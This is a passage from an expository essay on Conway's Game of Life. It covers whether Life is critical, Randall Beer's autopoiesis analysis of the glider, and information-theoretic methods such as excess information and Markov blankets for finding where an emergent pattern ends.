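with b = 1.377. The first factor is the power law. The second barely matters while t is small, but cuts the numbers down sharply once t passes T. On large boards whose opposite edges joined up, T was about 1,905 generations. The table shows how much difference the cutoff makes, using their values for b and T.

| Duration at least | Power law alone | With the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
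| 10 generations | 42% | 42% |
| 100 generations | 18% | 17% |
| 1,000 generations | 7.4% | 4.4% |
| 10,000 generations | 3.1% | 0.016% |

The power law and the formula with the cutoff are almost indistinguishable up to about a hundred generations, which helps explain why the dispute lasted. With b below 2, the power law alone would give disturbances an infinite average duration, whereas the formula with the cutoff gives an average of around 160 generations. None of the longer disturbances can begin with a flip at an isolated block, because the disturbances from the 16 flips that the experiment allowed there all end within four generations. Longer ones require a more delicate object, or a neighbouring object close enough for the debris to reach.

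How T grew with board size depended on the edges of the board. When opposite edges were joined, T grew until each side was about 128 cells long and then levelled off, in agreement with Bennett and Bourzutschky. When Blok and Bergersen treated everything beyond the edge as permanently dead, T was still growing at 512 cells a side, their largest board. But it had reached only 1,685, below the level where it stopped growing on the joined boards, so it might well have levelled off later. They estimated that finding out could take boards more than 1,100 cells wide. The joined boards are better evidence about an unlimited board, because they have no edge where a disturbance can be lost.

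Cornu and Hilhorst (2018), in *Density decay and growth of correlations in the Game of Life*, reached the same conclusion without disturbing the board. They followed tens of thousands of soups, on boards up to 512 cells wide, and measured how quickly the density of live cells approached its final value. The approach became exponential, with a characteristic time of about 1,800 generations, close to the cutoff that Blok and Bergersen had found by flipping cells. On a critical board, it would have followed a power law for longer as the board grew.

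They also measured the correlation length, the distance beyond which the state of one cell soon stops being useful for predicting another's. It grew slowly and levelled off at about 50 cells, give or take 10, after some 8,000 generations. In that time, a signal moving at Life's maximum speed of one cell per generation could have crossed 8,000 cells. Because they measured settling soups rather than damage spreading through ash, the result doesn't put a hard limit on any one disturbance, but it suggests that most disturbances stay local even when they last for thousands of generations.

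Life is nonetheless close to being critical, since small changes to its rule can keep boards active. Blok (1998), in *Extra! Extra! Critical Update on 'Life'*, gave each cell a fixed probability of updating in each time step. Boards settled when at least about 90.5 per cent of cells updated each time, and stayed active indefinitely below that. Akgün, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Deterministic scale-invariant dynamics in a logistic Game-of-Life model*, found a similar transition without randomness. They let cells take values between 0 and 1 and make only a fraction of the change that Life's rule calls for. Boards settled when the fraction was above 0.875 and stayed active at or below it. Life itself, in which every cell updates fully in each time step, is on the settled side in both experiments.

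Reia and Kinouchi (2014), in *Conway's game of life is a near-critical metastable state in the multiverse*, attribute this to the growth of empty patches. If every cell drew eight random neighbours afresh in each generation, 37 per cent of cells could stay live indefinitely. On the real grid, empty patches form by chance and grow. By their approximate calculation, the number of dead cells along the edge of such a patch rises by a factor of only 1.006 per generation. Empty space therefore replaces activity almost everywhere, but slowly enough for activity to persist for a long time.

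Gliders are the main exception to disturbances staying local, because a disturbance that ends within a few dozen cells may first send one across the board. Blok and Bergersen also made 2,000 flips on a board with no edges, which could grow without limit. The cutoff was 1,904 generations, give or take 71, almost the same as on the large joined boards, but they warned against relying on so little data. Gliders streamed away from the central debris throughout the run. They noted that later disturbances could hit these gliders and turn them into new clusters far from the centre, and that a glider from one cluster could then set off an avalanche in another. Such chains might produce more very long disturbances than the cutoff allows, perhaps enough to make an unlimited board critical after all.

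## The glider: Randall Beer's account of a self-maintaining pattern

A glider can carry a disturbance across the board and can also run into one. Since 2004 Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, has studied which surroundings a glider survives and what it turns into when it survives. He chose the glider to test a theory that explains what makes something alive without referring to DNA or reproduction. The theory's supporters had argued for it mostly in words.

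### Autopoiesis

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term autopoiesis, Greek for "self-production", in 1972. They defined an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produce components. These components must interact in ways that keep regenerating the network and mark it off as a distinct thing in space. In a living cell, chemical reactions produce enzymes, which keep the reactions going, and lipids, which form a membrane that holds the cell's contents together. *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (2026) contrasts this with a car factory, which produces cars rather than more factories.

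The definition deliberately leaves out reproduction. In *Biological Organisation and Viability*, an honours thesis that Beer supervised, Gaul (2025) points out that mules are alive but cannot reproduce. He adds that we need to know what an individual is before we can say that something has copied it.

Maturana and Varela distinguish a thing's organization from its structure. Its organization is the set of relations it must keep to remain that kind of thing, and its structure is the particular parts that currently have those relations. A cell constantly replaces its molecules but stays the same cell, and it dies when its organization breaks down. The processes in such a system form a network with operational closure, which means that each process depends on others in the network and helps bring about others. The network can still take in material and respond to what is outside it.

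Maturana and Varela define a system's cognitive domain as the set of all interactions it can undergo without losing its organization. Beer set out to list the whole cognitive domain of a glider, which nobody could do for a bacterium.

### From cells to a closed network

Beer treats the rule of Life as a kind of physics and builds a simple chemistry on it, with live and dead cells as the molecules. In his terms, a process takes a three-by-three square of cells and yields the next state of the middle cell. A production turns a dead cell live, a destruction turns a live cell dead, and the two kinds of maintenance keep a live cell live or a dead cell dead.

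One process enables another if its product is one of the nine cells that the other uses as input in the next generation. For example, a newly live cell is an input to nine processes in the next generation, its own and those of its eight neighbours.

A glider alternates between two forms, which Beer calls the wedge and the rocket.

```
Wedge      Rocket

. O .      O . O
. . O      . O O
O O O      . O .
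```

Each form can point in four directions and has a mirror image, which gives 16 possible gliders at any place on the board. The five live cells behave as a glider only if the cells around them are dead, so Beer counts every dead cell that touches a live one as part of the glider. The glider therefore has 22 cells, 5 live and 17 dead, and these are the same cells that Krakovna and Kumar's default mask would cover. In the drawing, dots mark the glider's dead cells, and the question marks and the letters a and b mark the 24 cells immediately outside it.

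```
  ? ? ? ? ?
  ? . . . b ?
? a . O . . ?
? . . . O . ?
? . O O O . ?
? . . . . . ?
? ? ? ? ? ? ?
```

The glider's dead cells act as a buffer. All the neighbours of a live cell belong to the glider, so nothing outside can affect whether a live cell survives to the next generation. Whatever surrounds a wedge, the same three of its live cells survive and the same two die. The surroundings can affect only the dead cells, by preventing births that would normally happen or causing extra ones. Beer compares this layer to a biological cell's membrane.

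To describe a glider anywhere on a board, Beer also needed processes whose outcome is partly undetermined. A dead cell at the glider's edge has some neighbours outside the glider, so whether it comes alive depends on the glider's surroundings. He calls this a partial process and leaves the outside cells unspecified.

*Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, 2024) gives the whole network. It has 352 processes, one for each of the 22 cells in each of the 16 gliders, and 5,912 links between them. Of these processes, 32 enable nothing else in the network and produce only "waste", cells that the glider leaves behind as it moves. The other 320 form the closed part.

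Only 22 of the processes happen in any one generation. The full network shows everything a glider can do while remaining a glider.

### All 16,777,216 surroundings

Each of the 24 cells around a glider can be live or dead, so there are 2^24, or 16,777,216, possible surroundings. In 2014 Beer tested all of them on two of the glider's 16 forms, the wedge and the rocket, with the rest of the board empty. He used symmetry to work out the results for the other 14. He counted a glider as surviving if any of the 16 forms was present in the next generation.

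The wedge survived in 72,440 surroundings, or 0.43 per cent, and the rocket in 22,496, or 0.13 per cent. Beer sorted these cases into six classes, named after colours, according to how the glider changed.

| Class | Change of form | Surroundings | Direction of travel afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Wedge to rocket | 8,320 | Same, as on an empty board |
| Blue | Wedge to wedge | 21,112 | Same |
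| Brown | Wedge to rocket | 8,192 | Reversed |
| Orange | Wedge to rocket | 34,816 | Reversed |
| Grey | Rocket to wedge | 15,456 | Same, as on an empty board |
| Green | Rocket to rocket | 7,040 | Turned by 90 degrees |

In the black and grey classes, the glider changes as it would if nothing were there. In the blue class, it skips the rocket and goes straight to the next wedge. The brown and orange classes lead to the two rockets that travel back the way the glider came. These two classes make up 59 per cent of the surroundings that a wedge survives.

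For a wedge, what happens to the glider depends largely on the cells marked a and b in the drawing. If both are dead, the glider can only carry on as normal or be lost. The blue class requires a to be dead and b to be live, while brown and orange require the opposite. If both are live, the glider is lost whatever the states of the other 22 cells.

The same surroundings can affect the two forms differently. Every blue arrangement destroys a rocket, and every green one destroys a wedge. Beer takes this to illustrate Maturana and Varela's principle that a system's response depends as much on its own state as on what disturbs it.

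Beer and his colleagues later obtained the same six classes without testing the surroundings. They started from the network of processes. Each process fixes the relative positions of nine cells, so they could fit the processes together like a jigsaw. This gave 16 arrangements, one for each glider, and the links between the arrangements gave the transitions. The agreement between the two methods is good evidence that the network is complete, but it does not settle whether the network should be called autopoietic.

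### A glider turned back

One of the brown transitions needs only four extra live cells, marked X below. The wedge on the left is travelling down and to the right.

```
With four extra cells          Without them

Gen. 0         Gen. 1          Gen. 1

X . O . . X    . . . . . .     . . . . . .
. . . O . .    . . . O . .     . O . O . .
. O O O . X    . . O O . .     . . O O . .
. . . . . X    . . O . O .     . . O . . .
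```

The three live cells that normally survive still do, and the usual birth in the bottom row, third column, still happens. The dead cell in the second row, second column, normally has three live neighbours and comes alive. Here the X at the top left gives it a fourth, so it stays dead.

On the right, the dead cell in the bottom row, fifth column, would normally have one live neighbour. The two lower X cells bring the total to three, so it comes alive. They also add one live neighbour to the dead cell in the second row, fifth column. That cell would then have three and come alive too, spoiling the result, but the X at the top right gives it a fourth live neighbour, so it stays dead.

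The four X cells have at most one live neighbour each, so they all die. This leaves a rocket heading up and to the left on an otherwise empty board. Four of its five live cells are where they would have been anyway, and the different position of the fifth reverses its course.

Life enthusiasts have many ways to turn a glider, but in every case Beer had examined, the mechanism destroys the glider and makes another a few generations later. The brown transition has a glider in every generation, so by Beer's criterion it is the same glider throughout.

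### After the first generation

The enumeration covers a single generation. An experimenter who chose new surroundings at each step could turn any of the 16 gliders into any other in at most four steps. On a real board, the surroundings also follow the rule, and they and the glider change each other. Maturana and Varela call this structural coupling.

Beer set the surroundings once and then let the board run. A wedge survived 72,440 arrangements of its surroundings for one generation, but only 4,458 of these for two, 2,362 for five and 2,241 for more than ten. The last figure is about one in 7,500 of all the arrangements he had tried. After the second generation, the surviving gliders either continued normally or were lost, so the encounter was effectively over for the long-term survivors.

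Beer also found that an observer who knows how the glider started can work out from its later state exactly which sequence of classes it went through. He measured this as information the glider carries about its past. By his own figures, very few sequences survive, so the observer has few to distinguish.

Adding the next ring of 32 cells would give 2^56 possible surroundings for each glider, too many to try, so Beer looked at a sample. One glider went through five disturbances before it fell apart. Another changed course and left a block behind, which happened often. A third split into two gliders that flew off separately.

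Two gliders on an otherwise empty board cannot alter each other's course and both survive, because a glider changes course only if there are live cells in at least two separate places around it, and another glider can supply them in only one. Beer found a case in which a wedge and a rocket met, with some extra live cells nearby, and both changed. The wedge skipped its rocket form but kept its direction, while the rocket turned 90 degrees. The two then travelled on together with their edges overlapping. He described this as a simple communicative interaction, although neither affected the other after the first step.

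In *Bittorio Revisited* (2020), Beer returned to structural coupling. Beer and colleagues explain that a full account must repeat the map of transitions at every location on the board, describe how the surroundings respond to the glider, and show how the glider's responses fit together with those of its surroundings. This is a large task even on a small board. On an eight-by-eight board whose opposite edges join, a glider can have any of 1,024 combinations of position and form, and each leaves about 4.4 trillion ways to set the remaining cells.

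### Where gliders come from and how they die out

Beer chose the surroundings in these studies. In his 2020 paper *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, he examined how gliders fare on randomly filled boards. He used 100-by-100 boards with opposite edges joined and tracked the average number of gliders over time. He ran 10,000 boards for each starting density, and 100,000 for some of the closer measurements.

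A few gliders are there by chance at the start. If each cell is live with probability p, a given glider needs 5 live cells and 17 dead ones, and there are 16 gliders to choose from. The expected number of gliders per cell is therefore

g(p) = 16 p⁵ (1 − p)¹⁷

The expected number of gliders is highest when p is 5/22, or about 0.23, the proportion of live cells in a glider. Even then, a board of 10,000 cells would contain only about 1.2 gliders on average.

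Almost all of these first gliders disappear within one generation because the cells around them are too crowded. Nearly all the gliders on the board by then have just formed from other debris. For starting densities between 0.2 and 0.6, the number of gliders rises quickly to a peak at around generation 60 and then falls slowly over several thousand generations. Throughout this time, new gliders form at almost the same rate as old ones disappear, and the slight difference between the two rates determines whether the total rises or falls. Beer concludes that it may be a mistake to look for a single moment when gliders originated, and suggests that the same may apply to life on Earth.

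At intermediate starting densities, gliders eventually die out. Beer found two narrow ranges, one low and one high, in which a few remained indefinitely. These ranges lie close to the densities at which boards begin to empty completely, around 6.5 and 76 per cent live. His explanation is that gliders need a fairly busy board to form and a sparse one to last, and these densities provide both.

The joined edges probably also help the glider survive. If it hits nothing on a board of this size, it returns to its starting point after 400 generations and then repeats the same path forever. On an unlimited board with equally sparse ash, it would keep entering new territory and eventually hit something.

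### The edge of survival

A pattern's viability constraint separates the conditions in which it survives from those in which it does not. In most models of living things, the modeler sets this constraint by hand, for instance by declaring a model cell dead when some chemical falls below a certain level. Beer and colleagues derived the glider's constraint from its own network, which they believe nobody had done before for any pattern that emerges from simpler parts.

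Tracking a moving glider required a larger area than the 2014 study had used, because the glider takes over some of the cells next to it, and the next state of those cells depends on the ring beyond. The glider, its immediate surroundings and the next ring have 22, 24 and 32 cells, and these 78 cells can be set in 2^78 ways. About 1.44 × 10^17 of the settings have a glider in the middle, and about 1.83 × 10^14 of those, or 0.13 per cent, still have a glider one generation later.

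These percentages make the glider look more fragile than it is in practice. They give equal weight to every arrangement, and in most arrangements about half the surrounding cells are live. In settled ash, fewer than 3% of cells are live. If live cells were scattered independently at that density, the 24 cells next to a glider would all be dead about half the time. Like Krakovna and Kumar's measure of robustness, a count of survivable surroundings is therefore not very informative until someone decides how likely each context is.

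The result also depends on what counts as death. Beer and his colleagues treat a pattern as gone if its organization breaks down even for one generation. By this standard, a block that loses a cell and regrows it has died and a new block has taken its place. An eater dies every time it eats a glider, since it takes four generations to recover its form.

Beer and his colleagues acknowledge that one could instead allow for immediate recovery, which would move the boundary. Gaul, in *Autopoiesis in RealLife Euclidean Automata*, considers how many generations of recovery to allow and calls the choice partly arbitrary. The allowance matters little for a glider, but the eater counts as robust only if recovery is allowed.

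Whether a glider survives also depends on which network is used to describe it. Gaul notes that someone who had only ever seen gliders flying in one direction could describe them with a smaller network, covering just the four gliders in that cycle. That network is closed too. Under that description, the glider that turned back would have died, and the one heading the other way would be something else. Beer's larger network includes all the rotations and reflections because he chose to count them as the same kind of thing. Gaul accepts that survival depends on this choice and says the right organization is the one observers find most useful.

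### Beyond Life

Gaul's thesis extends the theory to Larger than Life, a family of automata in which cells respond to a wider neighbourhood. A radius of 1 gives Life's three-by-three square, and a radius of 5 gives an eleven-by-eleven square. Some of these rules support larger counterparts of the block, the blinker and the glider. The moving ones are called bugs. The table gives the network size for some of the patterns he analysed.

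| Pattern | Radius | Processes | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block (Life) | 1 | 16 | 100 |
| Blinker (Life) | 1 | 30 | 306 |
| Glider (Life) | 1 | 352 | 5,912 |
| Four-by-four block | 3 | 100 | 3,364 |
| Seven-by-five blinker | 5 | 510 | 116,910 |
| Bug with a four-generation cycle | 5 | 1,539 | 137,323 |

A bigger network can have a narrower range of responses. The glider has 48 transitions between its 16 states. The bug has more than four times as many processes as the glider but only four transitions, one from each phase to the next, so it either continues as normal or disintegrates. This is partly because Gaul counted only forms that appear in empty space, and partly because more of the bug's cells are too deep inside it for the surroundings to affect in one generation.

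He then extended the theory to RealLife, in which space is continuous but time still moves in steps. A pattern there has infinitely many processes, so he replaced the network with a graphon, a mathematical object that describes the limit of larger and larger networks. He showed how to derive which surroundings a pattern can survive and gave evidence that, as blocks get larger, their networks approach the continuous version.

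Gaul's method does not work for every pattern. If a blinker's network includes only the transitions that occur in empty space, the method cannot recover the blinker's whole boundary, and someone has to fill in the missing dead cells by hand.

### Does a glider maintain itself?

A living cell needs a constant supply of energy and materials, while a glider can cross an empty board forever. Beer acknowledges this difference, calling the glider a toy model and saying that self-producing systems in a more realistic physics would need a flow of energy and matter. As a first step, he held particular cells on or off from outside. Some new patterns persisted only because of these cells, and in one case a block followed a held cell as it moved diagonally across the board. These patterns depend on something outside them, though a held cell is very different from a supply of energy and materials.

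Whether a glider has material turnover depends on what we count as its material. The rule recalculates every cell in every generation, so in one sense the glider replaces all its parts each time. But those parts are only states, and making a live cell uses nothing up, so a glider can never run out of parts.

The boundary raises a similar problem, because a biological cell makes its membrane, but most of the dead cells around a glider would be dead without it. Beer replies that the live and dead cells determine one another's next states, so both belong to the network. This is a good reason to include the dead cells in the glider, but a weaker reason to say that the glider produces them.

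A glider also does little that we could call repair. A glider that has just changed course is a complete glider in another state, with no damage to repair. If a disturbance leaves it with one wrong cell, it is no longer a glider by Beer's definition.

Maturana came to believe that only molecular systems could be autopoietic, which would exclude anything in Life. Gaul points out that the original definition does not require molecules, or even physical space. In 2014 Beer said that a formal proof that the glider meets the definition was still in progress. The following year he published an analysis that he says showed the networks satisfying "an interpretation" of the two conditions. That wording is fair, because the glider has a closed network and a boundary that the network depends on, but it has no metabolism and hardly any repair, which are much of what makes a cell's self-production an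 achievement.

### Is it cognition?

Beer acknowledges that Maturana and Varela's use of "cognitive" is unusual and controversial, and he offers "domain of interactions" as a neutral alternative. He defends their term by arguing that a system can register something about its surroundings only by changing in response and surviving. In this sense, a glider distinguishes six kinds of surroundings out of nearly 17 million. Gaul is happy for others to reserve the word for more complex behaviour, provided they accept that such behaviour is continuous with the glider's.

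The philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo argues that autopoiesis by itself gives a system only one standard, survival or destruction. He thinks things can go better or worse for the system while it is alive only if it also has adaptivity, the ability to detect that it is approaching the limits of its viability and move away from them. A bacterium that swims towards food before it starves is adaptive in this sense.

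Beer replied that the glider's responses already involve more than survival and destruction. Different surroundings leave it in different states, and some states are safer than others. A wedge can survive more than three times as many surroundings as a rocket. This shows that a glider's chances of survival vary while it exists, but nothing in the glider favours the safer state, because on an empty board every wedge becomes a rocket one generation later.

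The 2024 study raises a difficulty for Di Paolo's own proposal. A glider's survival can depend on cells in the second ring, which cannot affect it until two generations later, so the glider cannot respond to its distance from the limit. Gaul goes further and argues that the limit already reflects everything a system will do, so a bacterium that escapes starvation by swimming was never on a path to starvation. On his view, talk of avoiding the limit makes sense only when an observer ignores part of the system and asks what would have happened without it.

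That is correct for a deterministic world, but it may not trouble Di Paolo much. Comparing a bacterium with one that lacks the relevant sensor is a normal way to find out what the sensor contributes. A glider has no comparable part to remove.

### Survival without a target

Krakovna and Kumar can call a pattern robust only after someone has specified a target. Beer's account also starts with a choice, about which forms count as a glider, but the closed network then determines where the glider ends, which surroundings it survives and how it changes in each. Beer can also trace every result to the number of live neighbours around particular cells, whereas a robustness test shows only whether the board reached the target.

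The two approaches differ on replacement. Suppose the target is any board with a glider on it. If a glider crashes and another emerges from the debris ten generations later, the board meets the target again. Beer counts this as one glider destroyed and another created. He treats gliders in successive generations as the same only if the later one lies entirely within the area that the earlier one could have influenced. Anyone who cares whether a particular agent survives, and not just whether an agent of that kind exists, needs a distinction like this.

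Beer's account doesn't cover outcomes beyond the pattern itself. It could describe how Flint's robot stays in one piece, but not whether the robot moves the vase. A glider that turns back maintains itself as well as one that keeps going, and the account has no equivalent of getting closer to a goal or changing the goal. It also does little to rank patterns, because gliders, blinkers and blocks all have closed networks, including the block that Krakovna and Kumar compared to a bottle cap.

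Beer's account also starts from patterns that people already know. Beer knew what a glider looked like before he drew its boundary, and his method for building the network begins with a list of the pattern's forms. The method would not help him locate an individual on a board full of unfamiliar activity.

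## Finding where a pattern ends without drawing the line by hand

To find a glider without knowing its forms in advance, we need a boundary that moves with it. If we draw a fixed five-by-five square around a glider on an empty board, forty generations later the square is empty and the glider is ten cells away along the diagonal.

In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2017) describes an entity by its whole history. He defines a spatiotemporal pattern as a list of cells at particular generations, together with their states. He argues that a definition of an entity must allow it to spread over several cells and generations, to occupy different cells over time, and to be somewhere else, or missing, if the board starts differently. A glider does all of these. But a random scatter of cells from a board's history is also a spatiotemporal pattern, so we need a way to pick out the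 patterns that are entities.

### Local statistical complexity

In *Automatic Filters for the Detection of Coherent Structure in Spatiotemporal Systems* (2005), Shalizi, Haslinger and colleagues look for places where a good forecast requires a lot of information about the past. Each cell in each generation has a past light cone, containing every earlier cell that could have affected it, and a future light cone, containing every later cell it could affect. In a deterministic automaton, a cell's past cone determines its state, but its future cone also depends on cells outside the past cone, so the same past can lead to different futures.

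They record how often each future follows each past, and group together pasts whose futures have the same probabilities. Each group is called a causal state. The local statistical complexity of cell r in generation t is

C(r, t) = −log₂ Pr(s(r, t))

where s(r, t) is the cell's causal state and Pr is how common that state is. A state found at half of all points scores 1 bit, and one found at one point in 1,024 scores 10 bits.

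Shalizi and colleagues tested this on several automata with a single row of cells, and on a two-dimensional one that forms rotating spirals. In two of the one-row automata, rule 110 and rule 54, moving particles much like gliders stood out from a repeating background. One kind of particle in rule 54 is only a small shift in the background's rhythm and is hard to see by eye. Earlier researchers had identified it with a filter designed by hand for that rule, but the new method needed no rule-specific design.

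A structure that stands out may still have little influence. Shalizi and colleagues also measured sensitivity, by altering small patches in every possible way and recording how much of the later board changed. The walls between regions in rule 146 scored high on complexity but low on sensitivity, because the regions on either side drive the walls' movement. In rule 110 the correlation between the two measures was only 0.014. A search for agents that relied on complexity alone could therefore pick out passive structures moved by their surroundings.

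The score also depends on what else is on the board. As the background spreads and particles thin out, the particles' causal states become rarer and their scores rise, even if the particles are unchanged. Because each point gets its own score, someone still has to decide which high-scoring points belong to the same object.

### Excess information

Balduzzi (2011), in *Detecting emergent processes in cellular automata with excess information*, scores groups of cells rather than single points, and he tried his method on Life. It builds on effective information, which for a deterministic rule is

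ei = log₂(number of possible inputs / number of inputs that give the observed output)

A Life cell's next state depends on the three-by-three square centred on it, which has 512 possible arrangements. Of these, 140 make the centre live in the next generation. In 112 of them the centre has exactly three live neighbours, and in the other 28 it is already live and has exactly two. Seeing a live cell therefore gives log₂(512/140), or 1.87 bits, of information about the previous generation. A dead cell gives only 0.46 bits, because 372 arrangements lead to it.

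Excess information compares a group with its parts:

ξ = ei(whole) − [ei(part 1) + ei(part 2)]

Balduzzi calculates the excess using the split into two parts that gives the lowest value after adjusting for the parts' sizes. Two patches that do not interact have an excess of zero. A blank patch has a negative excess because neighbouring dead cells share many inputs, so adding their separate contributions counts much of the same information twice. A glider has a positive excess, which is highest when the earlier cells in the comparison are the ones the glider came from.

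Effective information can also trace a glider over longer distances. Balduzzi put a glider in a three-by-three square and slid a second square over the board as it stood 20 generations earlier. Effective information peaked where the glider's path crossed the earlier board. As the distance grew, most of the detail in the earlier square stopped mattering, and its 512 possible arrangements eventually fell into five groups, one for each of the glider's four phases and one for everything that never reached the later square. This is a good reason to describe distant events in terms of gliders rather than cells, and it does not rely on anyone recognizing a glider by eye.

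However, Balduzzi chose the squares himself and placed one on a glider. His results show that a grouping which follows the glider scores better than nearby alternatives, but they don't show that a search through all groupings would find it. His full definition requires such a search, and he acknowledges that large automata have a vast number of possible groupings.

The measure may also miss objects that do not change. Balduzzi applied it to Hopfield networks, simple models of memory that settle into stored states, and found that the excess was negative once a network had settled. He therefore excludes settled states from what he calls emergent processes. He did not calculate a value for a block or a waiting eater, but both are also settled states.

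### Integrated spatiotemporal patterns

Biehl, Ikegami and Polani (2016), in *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, object that Balduzzi's method imposes the same grouping of cells on every history, so it could not follow a glider that started somewhere else. This seems too strong, since his final formula selects a grouping for each particular output. Their own proposal avoids the issue by scoring a specific pattern in a specific history. If x is a spatiotemporal pattern and x₁ to xₙ are the parts of one way of dividing it, the evidence that x is integrated is

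mi(x) = log [p(x) / (p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(xₙ))]

The pattern counts as integrated if this is positive for every possible division.

Suppose a glider appears at a given place in one history in a thousand, and its next phase appears at the matching place one generation later, also in one history in a thousand. If the two were unrelated, both would appear in one history in a million. If the second follows the first nine times out of ten, both appear 900 times as often, and the evidence for integration is log₂ 900, or about 9.8 bits. Biehl and colleagues expect living things to score well in space as well as time because, unlike half a rock, which is just a smaller rock, half a bacterium is much rarer than a whole one.

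One test of the idea used a four-by-four Life board with joined edges, gave all 65,536 starting boards equal probability, and covered generations 8 to 10. The blank history scored 4.9, and the highest-scoring history scored 85.4. The next step was to score selections of 14 of the 16 cells in each generation of a history with a moving pattern. The best selection, which used different cells in different generations, scored 54.4, and the worst scored 32.5. When the starting board was shifted down by one cell, the best selection's score fell to 39.8, but shifting the selection down by one cell too brought the score back to 54.4.

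This is weak evidence that the method can track a glider. Each selection left out only two cells per generation, and the last result was guaranteed because the board looks the same from every cell. The board is also too small to hold Beer's glider, which has 22 cells including its dead border. Biehl and colleagues calculated the score for only one division, in which every cell is a separate part. Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient for a pattern to be integrated. Checking every division is impractical even for a modest pattern, because 22 cells can be divided in about 4.5 quadrillion ways. Biehl and colleagues call their results inconclusive about structures that matter for agents.

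### Perception and action

Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, take a set of entities as given and define what each one perceives and does. Someone could choose the set by integration or by using Beer's closed networks. To define perception, they compare all entities with the same history up to generation t. Two surroundings, e and e′, are the same perception if

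p(b | e, past) = p(b | e′, past) for every possible next step b

In Life, this means sorting surroundings by what they turn the entity into. If the entities are Beer's gliders, a wedge on a starting board has four perceptions, one for each class of surroundings that Beer found it could survive. Surroundings that destroy the wedge do not count as perceptions, because no entity is left for them to affect.

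The definition gives a unique answer only if two entities with identical pasts can never continue differently on the same board. Biehl found that integrated patterns can fail this condition, because two overlapping patterns may share a beginning and then diverge. What such a pattern perceives then depends on which of the overlapping patterns we compare it with.

Action is harder to define, because the rule determines every cell's next state. Biehl and Polani say that an entity acts if another entity could have occupied the same cells, in the same surroundings, and had a different next state. Someone who saw only the surroundings could not then predict what the entity would do. In standard models, where the agent always occupies the same variables, an entity can act in this sense exactly when the surroundings alone do not determine its next state.

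A glider meets this definition too easily. Here are two of Beer's 16 gliders:

```
Heading down      Heading up
and right         and right

. O .             . O .
. . O             . O O
O O O             O . O
```

The two glider phases, with their dead borders, cover the same 22 cells. On an otherwise empty board their surroundings are identical, but their next states differ. Each therefore acts, in Biehl and Polani's sense, only because the other could have been in its place. If we counted only gliders heading down and to the right as entities, no other phase would cover those 22 cells, and the wedge would no longer be acting. Biehl and Polani do not claim that such actions are purposeful, and they leave goals to later work.

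### Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside statistically. Once we know the state of the blanket, learning about the outside tells us nothing more about the inside:

P(inside, outside | blanket) = P(inside | blanket) × P(outside | blanket)

In 2013 the neuroscientist Karl Friston used Markov blankets to pick out organism-like clusters of interacting particles. He divided the variables into internal states, hidden states outside, and a blanket of sensory and active states between them. Biehl and colleagues think this method can handle an organism that exchanges particles with its surroundings, because the record of which particles interact changes over time. But in Life, each cell's eight neighbours never change, and they could not see how to make the blanket follow a moving pattern.

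Another difficulty is that the Game of Life is deterministic. If we know the starting board, every probability in the equation is 0 or 1. The equation then holds however we divide the cells, so every set of cells is a blanket. To get a more informative answer, we have to use a probability distribution over starting boards.

Whether a set of cells is a Markov blanket depends on the probability distribution we choose over boards. Suppose the board is empty except for two sites that may each hold a block, too far apart for the blocks to interact. If one coin toss decides whether both blocks are present or neither is, the ring of dead cells around the first site is not a blanket. The ring is dead in either case, but we can infer from the second block that the first is there. If we toss a separate coin for each block, the second block gives no information about the first, and the same ring is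 a blanket.

Lewandowski and colleagues use a ring as a region's input. The ring does not depend on probabilities, but every region has one, so it does not distinguish a glider from any other region.

A blanket therefore need not be a physical boundary. With separate coin tosses, a ring around a patch of permanently empty cells is also a blanket, although there is nothing inside it. *Hybrid Life* (2022) cites two 2021 works that criticize Friston's approach: *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues, and *A technical critique of some parts of the free energy principle*, by Biehl, Pollock and Kanai.

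### When two gliders collide

If two gliders collide and one glider emerges, it could be a survivor of the collision or something new. Biehl points out that filters such as local statistical complexity can highlight the gliders before and after, but do not settle this because they do not link a structure in one generation to a structure in the next. He finds that Friston's blankets, as first formulated, do not make this link either. In rule 54, most collisions between particles had the highest local statistical complexity of all, which fits a conjecture described in *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) that moving gliders carry information and their collisions process it. Balduzzi did not analyse a collision, but his measure could compare a grouping that contains both gliders with groupings that keep them apart. Nobody knows which would score higher.

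Integrated patterns do permit an answer, although a strange one. Suppose each of the three gliders appears in one history in a thousand, the two incoming gliders appear independently of each other, and the outgoing glider always follows when both are present. If we treat each glider as a single indivisible part, the two incoming gliders are not integrated, because their joint probability is exactly the product of their separate ones. But all three gliders together are integrated. Even the least favourable division, which separates one incoming glider from the other two, gives about 9 bits of evidence. The three gliders would thus form one Y-shaped entity, even though the incoming two were unrelated before they collided. Each incoming glider's own path could also be an integrated pattern, so the method might count one entity, two or more.

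Work from 2026 still requires such choices. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) defines an object as a box of cells that is not entirely blank and has a blank border. Each of two separate gliders fits this definition, but so does a larger box containing both. When the gliders collide and no blank border can separate them, only the larger box still fits.

*Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) allows individuals to split and merge. The method links regions in successive generations if a short program can turn the contents of each into the contents of the other. This barely constrains something as simple as a glider, because a chain of links can lead away from the glider through empty space. Doubrovinski therefore adds an intervention test, which replaces a region's contents with each possible alternative and checks whether which alternative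 was used can be determined from a later region. Two identical gliders can then count as separate individuals, because changing one need not affect the other.

His main example is the parity rule, under which a cell's next state depends on whether an odd or even number of its neighbours are live. He proves that a region q cells wide splits into four individuals by generation q. By the same approach, two colliding gliders in Life might count as a fusion. But the later region has to determine the replacement, to within a few bits, for at least three quarters of the alternatives. This is hard to satisfy in Life because many different arrangements die out and leave the same empty space.

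## Computers and constructors built in Life

Biehl and Balduzzi tried their methods on small boards and single gliders. Life enthusiasts have built patterns with hundreds of thousands of live cells, whose boundaries are known because someone placed every part. Some are working computers, and others make copies of themselves. These patterns suggest a quick argument that Life can contain agents: an agent's reasoning is a program, a general-purpose computer can run any program, and Life can contain a general-purpose computer. How much this argument proves depends on how the machines work and what surrounds them.

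### Signals and gates

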